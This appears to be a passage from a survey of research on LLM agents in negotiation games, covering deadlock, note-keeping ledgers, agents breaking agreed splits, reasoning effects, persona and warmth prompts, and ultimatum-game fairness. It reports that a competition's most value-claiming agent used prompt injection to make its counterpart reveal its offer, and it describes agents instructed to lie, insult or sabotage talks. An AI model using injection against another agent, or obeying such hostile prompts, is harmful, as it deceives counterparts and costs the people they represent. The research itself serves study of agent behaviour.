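In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured deadlock in price negotiations over cars, electronics and real estate. They tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, pairing each model as buyer with every model as seller, including itself. Each pair negotiated over 50 sampled products at five different buyer budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

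The deadlock rate is the share of all negotiations that reach round 30 without an agreement or an explicit rejection. What a deadlock means depends on the budget. For a product with a retail price of 100 and a wholesale cost of 60, the five budgets are:

| Budget level | How it is set | Amount | Prices within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail | 120 | 60 to 120 |
| Retail | Retail | 100 | 60 to 100 |
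| Mid | Halfway between retail and wholesale | 80 | 60 to 80 |
| Wholesale | Wholesale | 60 | 60 only, with no profit for the seller |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale | 48 | None |

At the lowest budget, the seller must not go below 60 and the buyer must not go above 48, so they are right not to make a deal. If they deadlock, neither side loses a worthwhile bargain, and the only failure is that the buyer didn't leave the negotiation.

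Deadlock was most common among weaker buyer models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Zhu and colleagues found in the transcripts that buyers often kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Much of the measured deadlock was therefore haggling that continued when no deal was available.

It is also unclear how far the buyers were at fault. GPT-4o classified each buyer message as accepting, rejecting or continuing, and only the buyer's message could end the talks, so a seller that had already named its final price could not walk out. The buyer's instructions were to "reject the offer" if the price was over budget, which is not the same as ending the negotiation. As printed, the prompt includes neither the 30-round limit nor any penalty for continuing. Sellers often claim a false minimum price, and a buyer lost nothing by asking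 again, so continuing was compatible with its instructions.

Agents made the opposite mistake in Lee's software-purchase dialogues, where they often gave up too early. Every prompt included a reminder that they could leave. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that an agent's readiness to leave depends heavily on how the prompt describes leaving.

Agents can also avoid deadlock by accepting a price that breaks the rules, and Zhu and colleagues found that weak models did this too. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of negotiations, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.7% for o3. As a seller facing a low-budget buyer, it sold below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations. The model that deadlocked most was also among the most likely to accept a deal it should have refused. This suggests poor tracking of its own price limits more than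 stubbornness.

### Losing track of the state of the talks

Negotiators who keep track of earlier moves can tell when the other side has already closed most of the gap. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) tested whether agents without such a record stall. Its wider question was whether models can stand in for people in simulations. A model used this way should act as a "sampler", which produces the same spread of outcomes as real people, rather than a "solver", which looks for the best move.

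Five agents negotiated over a regulation for up to 15 turns, with one agent acting per turn. Two of the three scenarios concerned limits on banks' trading with their own money. The industry was divided in one and united in the other. In the third scenario, an electricity authority, manufacturers, data centres, utilities and essential services argued over who should lose power first in an emergency. On its turn, an agent saw its own ranked goals, the scenario and the last five turns. It then chose one of five moves (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and added a short explanation. Every prompt stated that the authority would decide any unresolved issues after the last turn "based on positions taken".

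A program classified the outcome of each run from its last ten turns, without the agents ever signing a text. It recorded a compromise if at least 30% of the moves were concessions and these came from at least two agents. It recorded a consensus if at least 80% of the moves were support or concession and the last full round contained only those two types. In every other case the authority decided, and Andric counted the run as ending without agreement.

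With the standard prompt, agents reached agreement in one of 180 runs. They reached agreement in none of the 135 runs where the models' built-in reasoning was switched on, which let them think privately before answering. With a private "ledger", they reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs. The effect was largest for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (43 of 45 runs) and DeepSeek V3.2 (41 of 45), and smaller for GPT-4.1 (32 of 45) and GPT-5.2 (25 of 45).

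Before each move, the agent rewrote the ledger's five fields: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. Each field could hold up to five sentences. Only the agent wrote in the ledger, but it saw its previous entries, so it could keep a record of events from before the last five turns.

It might have worked by supplying information, by imposing structure, or by nudging agents to concede. Andric ran a series of controls to separate these explanations, most of them with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the divided-industry scenario:

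| What Andric changed | Runs with agreement |
|---|---|
| More room to write, without notes | 0 of 90 |
| A ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained | 0 of 15 |
| Free-form private notes | 0 of 15 |
| Five-field notebooks on other subjects | 0 of 60 |
| The ledger without the vocabulary of concession | 10 of 10 |

Andric concludes from the test with the ready-made summary that agents must write down the state of the talks themselves, because reading about it is not enough. The test does not quite support this. Agents chose "counter" on all 225 turns in those 15 runs, so the summary could only have shown that nobody had softened, which gives an agent little reason to soften first. A ledger in an agent's own words could also record a partial shift in position that the other agent had labelled a counter. Giving agents the finished ledgers from successful runs would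 be a fairer test of whether reading the information is enough.

The subject of the notes mattered more than their format or length. Agents whose notebooks had five fields about other subjects never reached an agreement. Agents with free-form notes never did either, although they softened at some point in seven of 15 runs.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the ledger pushes agents to concede. Agents still compromised every time when Andric removed the word "concession" and related terms, so the words themselves were not responsible. But making an agent record what each side has given up every turn still hints that it is expected to give things up. Nearly all the ledger agreements were compromises, which fits this explanation. Andric finds this uniformity as implausible as constant failure, and offers the ledger only as proof that agents can reach agreement under these rules. About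 a third of proceedings reach full consensus in American negotiated rulemaking, which the scenarios imitate.

None of this shows that the failures were avoidable. The agents had goals but no numerical payoffs, so nobody can check whether a settlement would have left them all better off than the authority's decision. The deadline might even have encouraged them to hold out, since they had some reason to keep restating their demands if the authority would base its decision on their stated positions.

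Andric answers this objection with simple scripted agents that played the divided-industry scenario under the same rules. Scripts that became more likely to concede as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Scripts that repeated "counter" every turn never reached agreement, and neither did scripts that conceded only after another party had softened. Andric takes the first result to show that holding out was not the only sensible policy. But the scripts had no interests to protect and conceded by rule. Their success shows that the program can register an agreement, but it is little evidence about whether the parties should have wanted one.

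The scripts are more useful for understanding how talks stall. The waiting scripts softened slightly in ten of their 15 runs but never reached an agreement, because most parties were still waiting for someone else to move. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning behaved similarly. In the electricity scenario, its agents softened in 14 of 15 runs and no two runs followed the same path, but every run ended with one party still rejecting another's core demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was closer to the hardline script and chose "counter" on all 675 turns.

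Technical faults could have produced the same pattern, because the program recorded "oppose" whenever it could not read a move. An outage at the model provider spoiled Andric's first batch of GPT-5.2 electricity runs, all of which would have looked like failed negotiations, so Andric discarded the batch and repeated it. In the remaining runs with built-in reasoning, unreadable or missing moves made up at most 8.9% of turns in any group of 15 runs. Treating all of them as concessions would have changed at most three results in a group.

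### Agreements that agents do not keep

Agents can also agree on terms and then fail to act on them. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents share a stock of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has private projects that earn points and need particular combinations of resources. One project, for example, needs three wood and two stone and earns 50 points. In each of four rounds, the agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round.

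As in the Nash demand game, a round is void if the agents together ask for more than is available, but here they talk first. Suppose there are ten units of wood, and the agents agree that one will take six and the other four. If the first then asks for seven and the second asks for four, the total is 11 and neither gets any points, even from projects that needed no wood.

Yao and colleagues ran 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone on the first attempt when shown both agents' projects. The agents still overdrew the resources in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 6.9% when the two agents' best plans were fully compatible, and 24.7% when the best joint result was half the sum of what each could earn alone.

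Agents overdrew much less when they could talk. In the most competitive scenarios of Yao and colleagues' self-play games, they overdrew in 30.5% of rounds with messages and 78% without. Different models often did better together than copies of the same model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini overdrew in 10.6% of the most competitive rounds when paired with each other, compared with 30.0% and 22.7%, respectively, in self-play.

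A language model that labelled the transcripts found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of the overdrawn rounds. Yao and colleagues describe two ways this happened. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new allocation from scratch when it was time to buy, and its private reasoning did not mention its own proposal. In other cases an agent proposed a plan, the partner accepted, and the proposer then switched to a plan worth more to itself.

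The second pattern might be deliberate betrayal or confusion, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two. But the rules of the game make betrayal a poor strategy in many cases. If an agreement uses up the whole supply of a resource, an agent that asks for more than its agreed share gains only if its partner asks for less than agreed. Otherwise it destroys its own reward too. An agent that asks for more anyway has probably lost track of the agreement or failed to consider what its partner will do.

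The 41.7% figure is rough because the labelling model agreed only moderately with human annotators on a sample of 40 rounds (Cohen's kappa was about 0.4 or more for this label, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The overdraw rate does not depend on those labels, because the game counts purchases directly.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the problem was that agents didn't know each other's needs. In 120 games with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, they showed both agents all the projects at the start. Overdraws fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, and the pair's share of the best possible joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, so private information had caused some of the losses. But the share of rounds in which agents abandoned agreements fell only slightly, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

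Full information made agents more likely to stick with a poor division. Without it, the pair repeated the same allocation in 23.1% of the cases where it could have improved on an earlier result. With it, the pair did so in 46.7%. Agents this rigid still reach a deal, but it is worse than another they could have found, partly because they stopped looking. They did respond to outright failure. Across all the games with an unchanged scenario, they repeated an allocation only 0.6% of the time after an overdraw, and they earned points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdraw.

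These results suggest a way to interpret the 2024 experiments by Davidson and colleagues, in which agents often had matching terms in their notes but failed to conclude a deal. Agents can be willing to compromise and reach the same terms, yet still fail to turn those terms into matching actions.

### What reasoning changes

If agents stall because they forget, miscalculate or fail to see a workable deal, giving them time to think should help. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models with reasoning switched on and off in three self-play games, each in English, German and Italian. In one of them, a standard bargaining task called Deal or No Deal, two players discuss how to divide items such as books, hats and balls, which have different private values for each player. Each player can send up to five messages. Both then submit a secret claim, and if the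 claims are incompatible, both get zero.

In another game, the players agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon with a weight limit. In the third, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and they have to make their grids match. The score for each game runs from 0 to 100. It multiplies the share of games in which the models followed the rules by the quality of the results, so it is not an agreement rate. The English scores for Deal or No Deal were:

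| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 22.5 | 57.9 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 | 24.3 |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except Llama. It raised GPT-5's average across all games and languages from 61.1 to 92.5, at about four times the cost. Llama's average fell from 35.7 to 15.1, but its reasoning version was a separate model, retrained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. That version broke the rules of Deal or No Deal more often than most models, and a single wrongly formatted proposal ends that game. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes an agent harder to bargain with.

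Longer reasoning was not always better, either. Hakimov and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for repeated thoughts or actions in a sample of transcripts. It found such loops in about 34% of the retrained Llama's reasoning traces and 54% of Nemotron's, and both models scored poorly. Qwen-3 looped in 60% of its traces and still did well, although it generated almost four times as many tokens (chunks of text) as the other models.

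The large gains for GPT-5 seem to conflict with Andric's finding that reasoning left the endings unchanged. Andric's zero in 135 slightly overstates that finding, since a repeat of the 45 DeepSeek runs with more room to think produced two agreements. That is still a far smaller improvement than Hakimov and colleagues saw.

The two tests require different skills. In Deal or No Deal, the items have numerical values, so a model that thinks for longer can work out which division gives each player what it values most. In half of these games, both players also had instructions to maximise their combined score, so their interests did not conflict. In the other half, the quality score measured whether one player could have gained without the other losing, but not how the players shared the benefit. Reasoning can raise such scores by helping the players calculate more accurately and submit compatible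 claims.

Andric's agents had nothing to calculate. They had written goals, five possible moves and a deadline after which someone else would decide. To reach a deal, at least two parties had to start making concessions and keep making them, but a model can reason carefully about its own goals and still conclude on every turn that a counterproposal is the safest move. Failure to agree was also explicitly worth zero in Deal or No Deal, while Andric's prompts did not assign it a score. The models differed too, so the two studies do not show which of these differences matters most.

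Earlier evidence also suggests that the content of an agent's reasoning matters as much as whether it reasons at all. In the six-party games that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, GPT-4 did far worse when it had to list candidate packages before speaking. Andric's ledger directed agents' attention to what each side had already conceded, and it had the opposite effect. In the one clean test of reasoning combined with a ledger, DeepSeek V3.2 reached agreement in 12 of 15 runs, compared with none of 15 with reasoning alone.

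## What happens when agents are told to be tough, warm or selfish

Experimenters have told agents to insult the other side, beg, sympathise or sabotage, and have measured what each approach earned. The results depend on whether they count failed negotiations as zero or leave them out. Leaving them out makes tough agents seem more successful than they are.

### Insults and begging in NegotiationArena

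In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 in three games on NegotiationArena, a test platform they built. All four models have long since been superseded.

In the price game, a seller with a cost of 40 negotiates for up to ten turns with a buyer who values the object at 60. In the multi-turn ultimatum game, one player holds $100 and the two must agree on a split or both get nothing. Unlike in the standard version, the second player can make counteroffers, and talks can last up to eight turns. In the resource game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each tries to maximise its total. X and Y count equally, so no trade can raise both totals. By the definitions used so far, this game never has an available deal, and an agent that refuses every trade makes no mistake.

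Even without special instructions, an agent's role strongly affected how well it did. In the ultimatum game, the player who started with the money came out ahead in 77% to 100% of decisive games, depending on the pairing. In the price game, the buyer usually had the advantage, and GPT-4 paid only 41 on average.

Bianchi and colleagues then had GPT-4 play against itself. They gave the first player ordinary instructions and told the second either to scheme, humiliate and insult its opponent (the "cunning" version) or to fake desperation and beg (the "desperate" version). Each version played 80 games of each type.

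With ordinary instructions, the second player in the ultimatum game almost never got more than half the money. The cunning player got more than half in 82% of the games that ended in a deal with an unequal split, but its average payoff was about 49, much the same as before. Insults sometimes won a bigger share and sometimes prevented a deal. The average also includes ties and counts each failed negotiation as zero. If the cunning player had received 65 in every agreed game, for example, an average of 49 would mean that it reached a deal in about 75% of its games.

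Bianchi and colleagues found that begging could raise payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4. The first player always had ordinary instructions, so the experiments tested hostility and begging only against an opponent that did neither, and two cunning players might fail to agree far more often.

When GPT-4 played a buyer who valued the object at about ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned to treat negotiation as meeting in the middle, even when the middle was worse for it than the seller's price.

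### What warmth and dominance earned in a large competition

A tactic that works against one standard opponent may fail against many different ones. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Entrants practised on simple sales and a lease negotiation, then submitted a final prompt. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer, producing about 120,000 negotiations. The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between agents came from their prompts.

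GPT-4.5 gave each prompt two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much it emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and one for how much it emphasised dominance (assertiveness, competitive tactics and self-interest). One of the researchers checked a subset of the scores.

The scores reflect the prompt's manner more than the size of its demands. "The Art of the Deal", which told its agent to lie, bluff and issue ultimatums, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. "Mr. Nice Guy", which told its agent to thank the other side constantly but also to suggest paying $0 for a table, scored 95 for warmth and 25 for dominance.

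Vaccaro and colleagues report regressions that can be used to estimate how outcomes change as either score rises from 0 to 100 while the other stays the same. The deal percentages below assume a dominance score of zero.

| Outcome | Warmth from 0 to 100 | Dominance from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal on price | Rises from 55% to 73% | No clear change |
| Chance of a deal on several issues | Rises from 57% to 73% | No clear change |
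| Agent's points on several issues, all negotiations | Up 259 | No clear change |
| Agent's points on several issues, agreed deals only | Down 61 | Up 41 |
| Value claimed on price, all negotiations | No clear change | No clear change |
| Value claimed on price, agreed deals only | No clear change | No clear change |

In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents got slightly worse terms, giving up 61 points per deal, or about 3% of what an agent typically earned from one. They still earned more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got slightly better terms without reaching noticeably fewer deals. The paper's abstract describes these effects on the terms of agreed deals as general, but its regressions show neither effect in the price negotiations.

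Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in any of these outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not assign warmth at random, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. One entry, called "Loser", consisted of an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored zero for both warmth and dominance, so any poor results it got make cold prompts look worse.

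The benefit of warmth may also be smaller with newer models. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini missed far more of the available deals than any newer model. If an agent already closes nearly every available deal, warmth can prevent few failures, but it could still lead to worse terms for the agent.

The agent that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection and a repeated question rather than toughness. Its prompt included text designed to override another model's instructions, which made the other agent reveal what it might offer. Whenever the other agent then proposed something worse, the attacker asked how it was supposed to accept that, a question popularised by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The attacker ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on its counterparts. The best all-round agent instead prepared at length in private, working out its priorities, its walk-away point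 and the other side's likely interests. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, compared with roughly 68% across the competition, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

### Greedy and sabotaging agents in group talks

When several agents negotiate, one agent's instructions can affect everyone else's result. Abdelnabi and colleagues normally told all six agents in their project negotiation to compromise. In other runs, they instructed one or more agents to be greedy, or one to be a saboteur, without telling the others.

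They describe the difference between a compromising agent and a greedy one as a difference in weights. Each agent picks a package π that clears its own threshold and maximises

*w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(π) + Σ *w*ⱼ*S*ⱼ\*(π),

where *S*ᵢ is its own score, *S*ⱼ\* is its guess at party *j*'s score, and the *w* terms are the weights it places on them. A compromising agent gives itself no more weight than anyone else. A greedy agent gives itself much more.

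Suppose one package is worth 80 to an agent and 45 to each of the other five parties, while another is worth 60 to the agent and 55 to each of the others. With equal weights, the totals are 305 and 335, so an agent seeking compromise picks the second. If the agent counts its own score ten times, the totals become 1,025 and 875, and it picks the first. Abdelnabi and colleagues conveyed these weights to the agents only through general instructions, such as to aim for a balanced deal or maximise their own benefit, and left each agent to choose its own proposals.

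A greedy agent still had an incentive to reach a deal, because it received only its minimum threshold if the negotiation failed. The success rate fell anyway, although the other agents sometimes adapted by offering the greedy agent more. Greed can therefore benefit the greedy agent when a game succeeds, but the extra failures hurt the whole group.

The saboteur scored more if the talks failed than the 100 points it could get from its best package. Its instructions were to wreck the talks, or at least to get as much as possible if a deal looked likely. They also suggested isolating one party by promoting packages that that party would oppose and others might support. Abdelnabi and colleagues named the victim in some runs and let the saboteur choose one in others.

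By the definitions used here, the saboteur was not stubborn, because no package was better for it than failure. The other five could still have had a deal available, since the rules did not require the saboteur's consent. But all five had to clear their thresholds, whereas the normal game let one party fall short. Fewer packages can pass under the stricter rule, so some of the fall in success could have happened even if the saboteur had done nothing.

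### Assigned personalities and the number of issues

Experimenters can also give an agent a whole personality rather than a single attitude. Most such experiments use the Big Five traits from psychology, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) ran 1,500 simulations with agents assigned these traits. The agents agreed more often when the issues were more complex and the parties valued them unequally.

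Davidson and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4. Two copies of the model reached agreement less often when the negotiation included a second contested issue, and hardly ever when the two sides also had different priorities.

The payoff for failing could explain this conflict. If two parties must divide 100 points on a single issue and each needs at least 60, no division works. But if there are two issues, and one party values the first at 70 and the second at 30 while the other values them the other way round, each can take the issue it values more and get 70. Adding the second issue has made a deal possible. In Davidson and colleagues' games, a compromise near the middle already beat failure, so a second issue could only make agreement more valuable.

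How an experiment records agreement also affects its results. Davidson and colleagues required both agents' private notes to match on every issue, so each extra issue gave them another chance to differ. A protocol in which one side accepts the other's whole package avoids this problem. Personality is another possible cause, since an agreeable agent may accept a package that an agent told to maximise its own payoff would reject. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of issues while keeping the payoff for failure, the acceptance rule and the personalities fixed.

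### Personality prompts compared with people

If a personality prompt gives an agent something like a human disposition, agents and people with the same traits should behave alike. Two experiments tested this with a role-played dispute between an online seller and a buyer who had ordered a sports jersey for a sick nephew. The two are already angry with each other and argue about a refund, negative reviews and an apology. The researchers had 248 dialogues between people with known Big Five scores, and gave agents personalities drawn from the same distribution.

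In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran 250 self-play disputes with each of four models. An agent could end the dispute by accepting an offer or walking away. The walk-away rate was 53% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and close to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models had the same scenario and personalities drawn from the same distribution, so the gap must come from the models or from how each one interpreted the prompts. The rate does not measure how many of Gemini's walk-outs gave up an available deal.

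Angry language was a poor predictor of which agents would walk away. All four models expressed more anger than the people did, and Claude expressed the most, yet it hardly ever walked away. On a measure that adds up the intensity of anger over a conversation, the human average was 0.286 and Claude's was 0.367 higher. Claude's mix of proposals, threats, appeals to rules and other tactics was also the closest to the human mix. An automatic classifier rated the anger, so the scores measure an agent's wording, not its determination.

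*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, by Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), examines whether particular traits have the same effects in agents as in people. They ran 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then estimated how an agent's final score depended on its own traits, its partner's traits and its role.

More agreeable agents got lower scores in all three models. Some of this effect may come from what these agents wanted rather than how readily they conceded, because the prompts also made them care more about the apology, to match a pattern in the human data. No trait significantly predicted a person's score in the human data, but with 248 dialogues, a small effect of agreeableness could have gone undetected. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, and none of the models reproduced this pattern.

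Whether an agent was buying or selling made a much larger difference. GPT-4o mini scored about 34 points more as the seller than as the buyer, while Claude scored about 24 points more as the buyer. Human buyers scored about 6 points more than human sellers. Someone who had seen GPT-4o mini only as a seller could easily have mistaken the effect of its role for toughness.

Agreeableness hurt agents in the disputes, but warm agents earned more overall in the competition because warmth prevented failures. In the disputes, agreeableness did not significantly affect whether an agent stayed in the talks in any of the three models. Agreeable agents there seem to have lost out by being accommodating, without getting the extra deals that made up for it in the competition.

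### Disposition or obedience

When an agent acts tough because its prompt tells it to, this mainly shows that it can follow a prompt. In one price game that Bianchi and colleagues quote, GPT-4 plans in its private reasoning to add an insult "to fit the cunning and sly character I am supposed to portray". *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), which uses a similar price game, gives the example of a seller that plans to "act desperate" while opening at 80, twice its cost. In both cases the written reasoning describes playing a role, though such reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does.

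The competition depended on agents following instructions in this way. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it had followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests. We can therefore learn a lot from their results about which instructions work, but very little about how GPT-4o-mini would bargain without such instructions.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received Big Five profiles and then took a personality test. Their answers matched the assigned profiles, with large effects on all five traits. But a model can do this by predicting how a person with that profile would answer, so matching answers don't show that it will bargain like that person. In the jersey disputes, the same kind of prompt produced effects on bargaining that do not appear in people.

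Behaviour is better evidence of a disposition if it persists when the instructions change, or if it differs between models with the same instructions. GPT-4 kept offering more than the seller had asked under different instructions, and Gemini and Claude walked away at different rates under the same ones. Even such tendencies can be specific to one version of a game. As the responder in the standard ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted virtually every offer above zero. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn, so that the player who had held the money at the start now had to accept or reject the other's proposal. The choice was still between a small amount and nothing, but GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller. In the standard version, it had sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name in its reasoning, so it may have been applying a memorised rule.

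A model's obedience still matters for the risk of conflict, because people will write hostile instructions. Entrants in the competition wrote prompts that called for lies and threats, and the entrant behind the injection attack reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools. A model that doesn't tend to hold out by default could still lose available deals if a user told it never to back down. Tests need neutral instructions to show how the model bargains by default and hostile ones to reveal this risk.

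## What agents treat as a fair split of a single sum

Researchers often use the ultimatum game to study what an agent considers fair. The responder's answer is easier to interpret than the proposer's offer, because refusing a positive offer costs the responder money, and a one-shot game has no later round in which a reputation for toughness could help. An agent that understands the game and still refuses may care about fairness, or it may be imitating a person who does.

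A generous offer can come from fairness or from fear of refusal. Suppose a responder always accepts 5 out of 10 but accepts 2 only half the time. A proposer who cares only about money earns 5 by offering half and 4 on average by offering 2, so it offers half. The dictator game removes this fear because the other player can't refuse. A selfish player then keeps everything, so any gift needs another explanation.

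People tend to favour equal splits and often reject offers below about 30% of the total, according to earlier experiments cited in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024). Rejection rates vary between experiments. In the human data used as a benchmark in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), 81% of responders accepted an offer of a fifth of the money.

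### Early results with GPT models

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) tested whether models could reproduce this pattern. They wrote a short scenario in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The text stopped just before her decision. They measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject" for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names. The offers came from a fixed list, so no agent played the proposer.

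The largest of the five OpenAI models tested on this game, text-davinci-002, closely matched human acceptance rates. It almost always predicted that the character would accept $5 or more, and rarely that the character would accept $0 or $1. The smaller models' predictions did not depend on the size of the offer.

The large model's answers also depended on the characters' titles. When the offer was $2, the average acceptance rate was 60% if a woman made it to a man and 20% if a man made it to a woman. An agent applying its own standard of fairness would have no reason to treat "Mr." and "Ms." differently, so the answers look like predictions about characters, and Aher and colleagues presented them as simulations of people. They thought the models had almost certainly seen descriptions of these experiments in training. To guard against this, they wrote new versions of the paper's other three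 experiments, but not of the ultimatum game.

Coletta and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar sentence to complete. They told it to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry "who cares a lot about fairness", and collected ten answers for each offer out of $10. They then trained a small neural network to copy the answers and paired it with a proposer program that learned by trial and error which offers earned it the most money.

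| Responder | Offers it refused | Where the proposer settled |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to earn money | None | A lopsided split in its own favour |
| Copy of the "human" Jerry | Below 20% | $8 for itself, $2 for the responder |
| Copy of the "fair" Jerry | Unequal splits | About half each |

The proposer sought only money in all three cases, yet it learned to offer half to the "fair" Jerry. A proposer can therefore make an equal offer without caring about fairness. GPT-4's "human" Jerry was also somewhat easier to satisfy than one would expect from the usual 30% figure.

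### The Heidelberg study of dark personality

Ferraz's group, based partly at Heidelberg University, examined whether a selfish personality changes how agents play each role. They used the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, a psychological measure of how far someone puts their own gain first, even when that harms others. They wrote prompts describing five levels of D, from an agent that puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain (level 1) to one that is ruthless and may even enjoy the suffering of others (level 5).

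Ferraz and colleagues tested 17 open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, all small enough to run on local machines. Proposers could either split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. Every responder was offered €8. The agents never played each other, and each of the more than 400,000 decisions was a separate call to a model with no memory of the others.

| Level of D | Agents proposing an equal split | Agents refusing €8 |
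|---|---|---|
| 1 (least selfish) | 91% | 31% |
| 3 | 42% | 8% |
| 5 (most selfish) | 17% | 25% |

The first of four hypotheses, that proposers with higher D would offer less, held for all 17 models. People showed the same trend, but it was less steep: the share of equal offers fell from 90% at the lowest level of D to 34% at the highest.

The second hypothesis was that responders with higher D would accept unfair offers more readily. Ferraz and colleagues rejected it because acceptance rose up to level 3 and then fell, although it was still slightly higher at level 5 than at level 1.

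The results partly supported the third hypothesis, that the effects would hold across models and sampling settings. Making the models' output more or less random changed little, but the size of the personality effect varied widely between models. Finally, Ferraz and colleagues expected the agents to resemble people without fully matching them, and concluded that this was the case.

That last conclusion is uncertain for responders. The paper describes people with high D as accepting unfair offers more often in some passages and refusing them more often in others. The reported statistics fit the second description. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the comparison doesn't show whether the agents departed from human behaviour.

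The result for proposers has a different problem. Their prompt ended with a sample answer that chose the equal split and gave a low D-Factor as the reason, hinting that a low score matched that option. Responders had no such example, and their answers showed no steady trend. The personality descriptions were blunt enough to influence proposers without the hint, but every proposer with an assigned personality saw it.

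The actual risk of refusal was too low to make an equal split the more profitable offer in this game. A proposer who offers €8 keeps €32 if the responder accepts, so this offer earns more on average than an equal split when the chance of acceptance is above 62.5% (0.625 × 32 = 20). Human and artificial responders both accepted about 80% of the time, so it earned roughly €26 on average. An agent that proposed half was giving up money for the sake of fairness, acting out its description, or expecting more refusals than there were.

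Ferraz and colleagues also report that agents made equal offers 53% of the time, compared with 81% for people. The agents were spread evenly across the five levels of D, whereas the 81% rate implies that few people scored high on D, so the difference does not mean that models are more selfish by default.

The averages also hide large differences between models, and no single split describes what these models treat as fair. Five models accepted €8 every time at every level, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 refused it about 80% of the time. The share of proposals that offered an equal split ranged from 2% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 86% for Llama 3.2 and Dolphin 3.

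### Reasoning models under induced emotion

In human studies, sad people refuse unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood, and disgusted people refuse them more often still. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models show the same shifts. They used sums from $5 to $15 and offered the responder every whole-dollar amount below half, giving 47 combinations. The offers again came from a fixed list rather than from an agent. The model had to answer with one word, and some versions of the prompt told it to maximise its payoff.

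The researchers induced emotions either by describing them in the prompt, through a persona or a short scene, or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations while it generated text. They tested Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters (each with reasoning on and off), two sizes of Llama 3.1, and reasoning and ordinary versions of Olmo 3.

Sadness and disgust increased refusals in most of these models. The main exception was the ordinary version of Olmo 3, where the shifts were weaker or reversed. Tak and colleagues report standardised effect sizes rather than percentages, so their results show the direction of the change but not how many offers each model refused.

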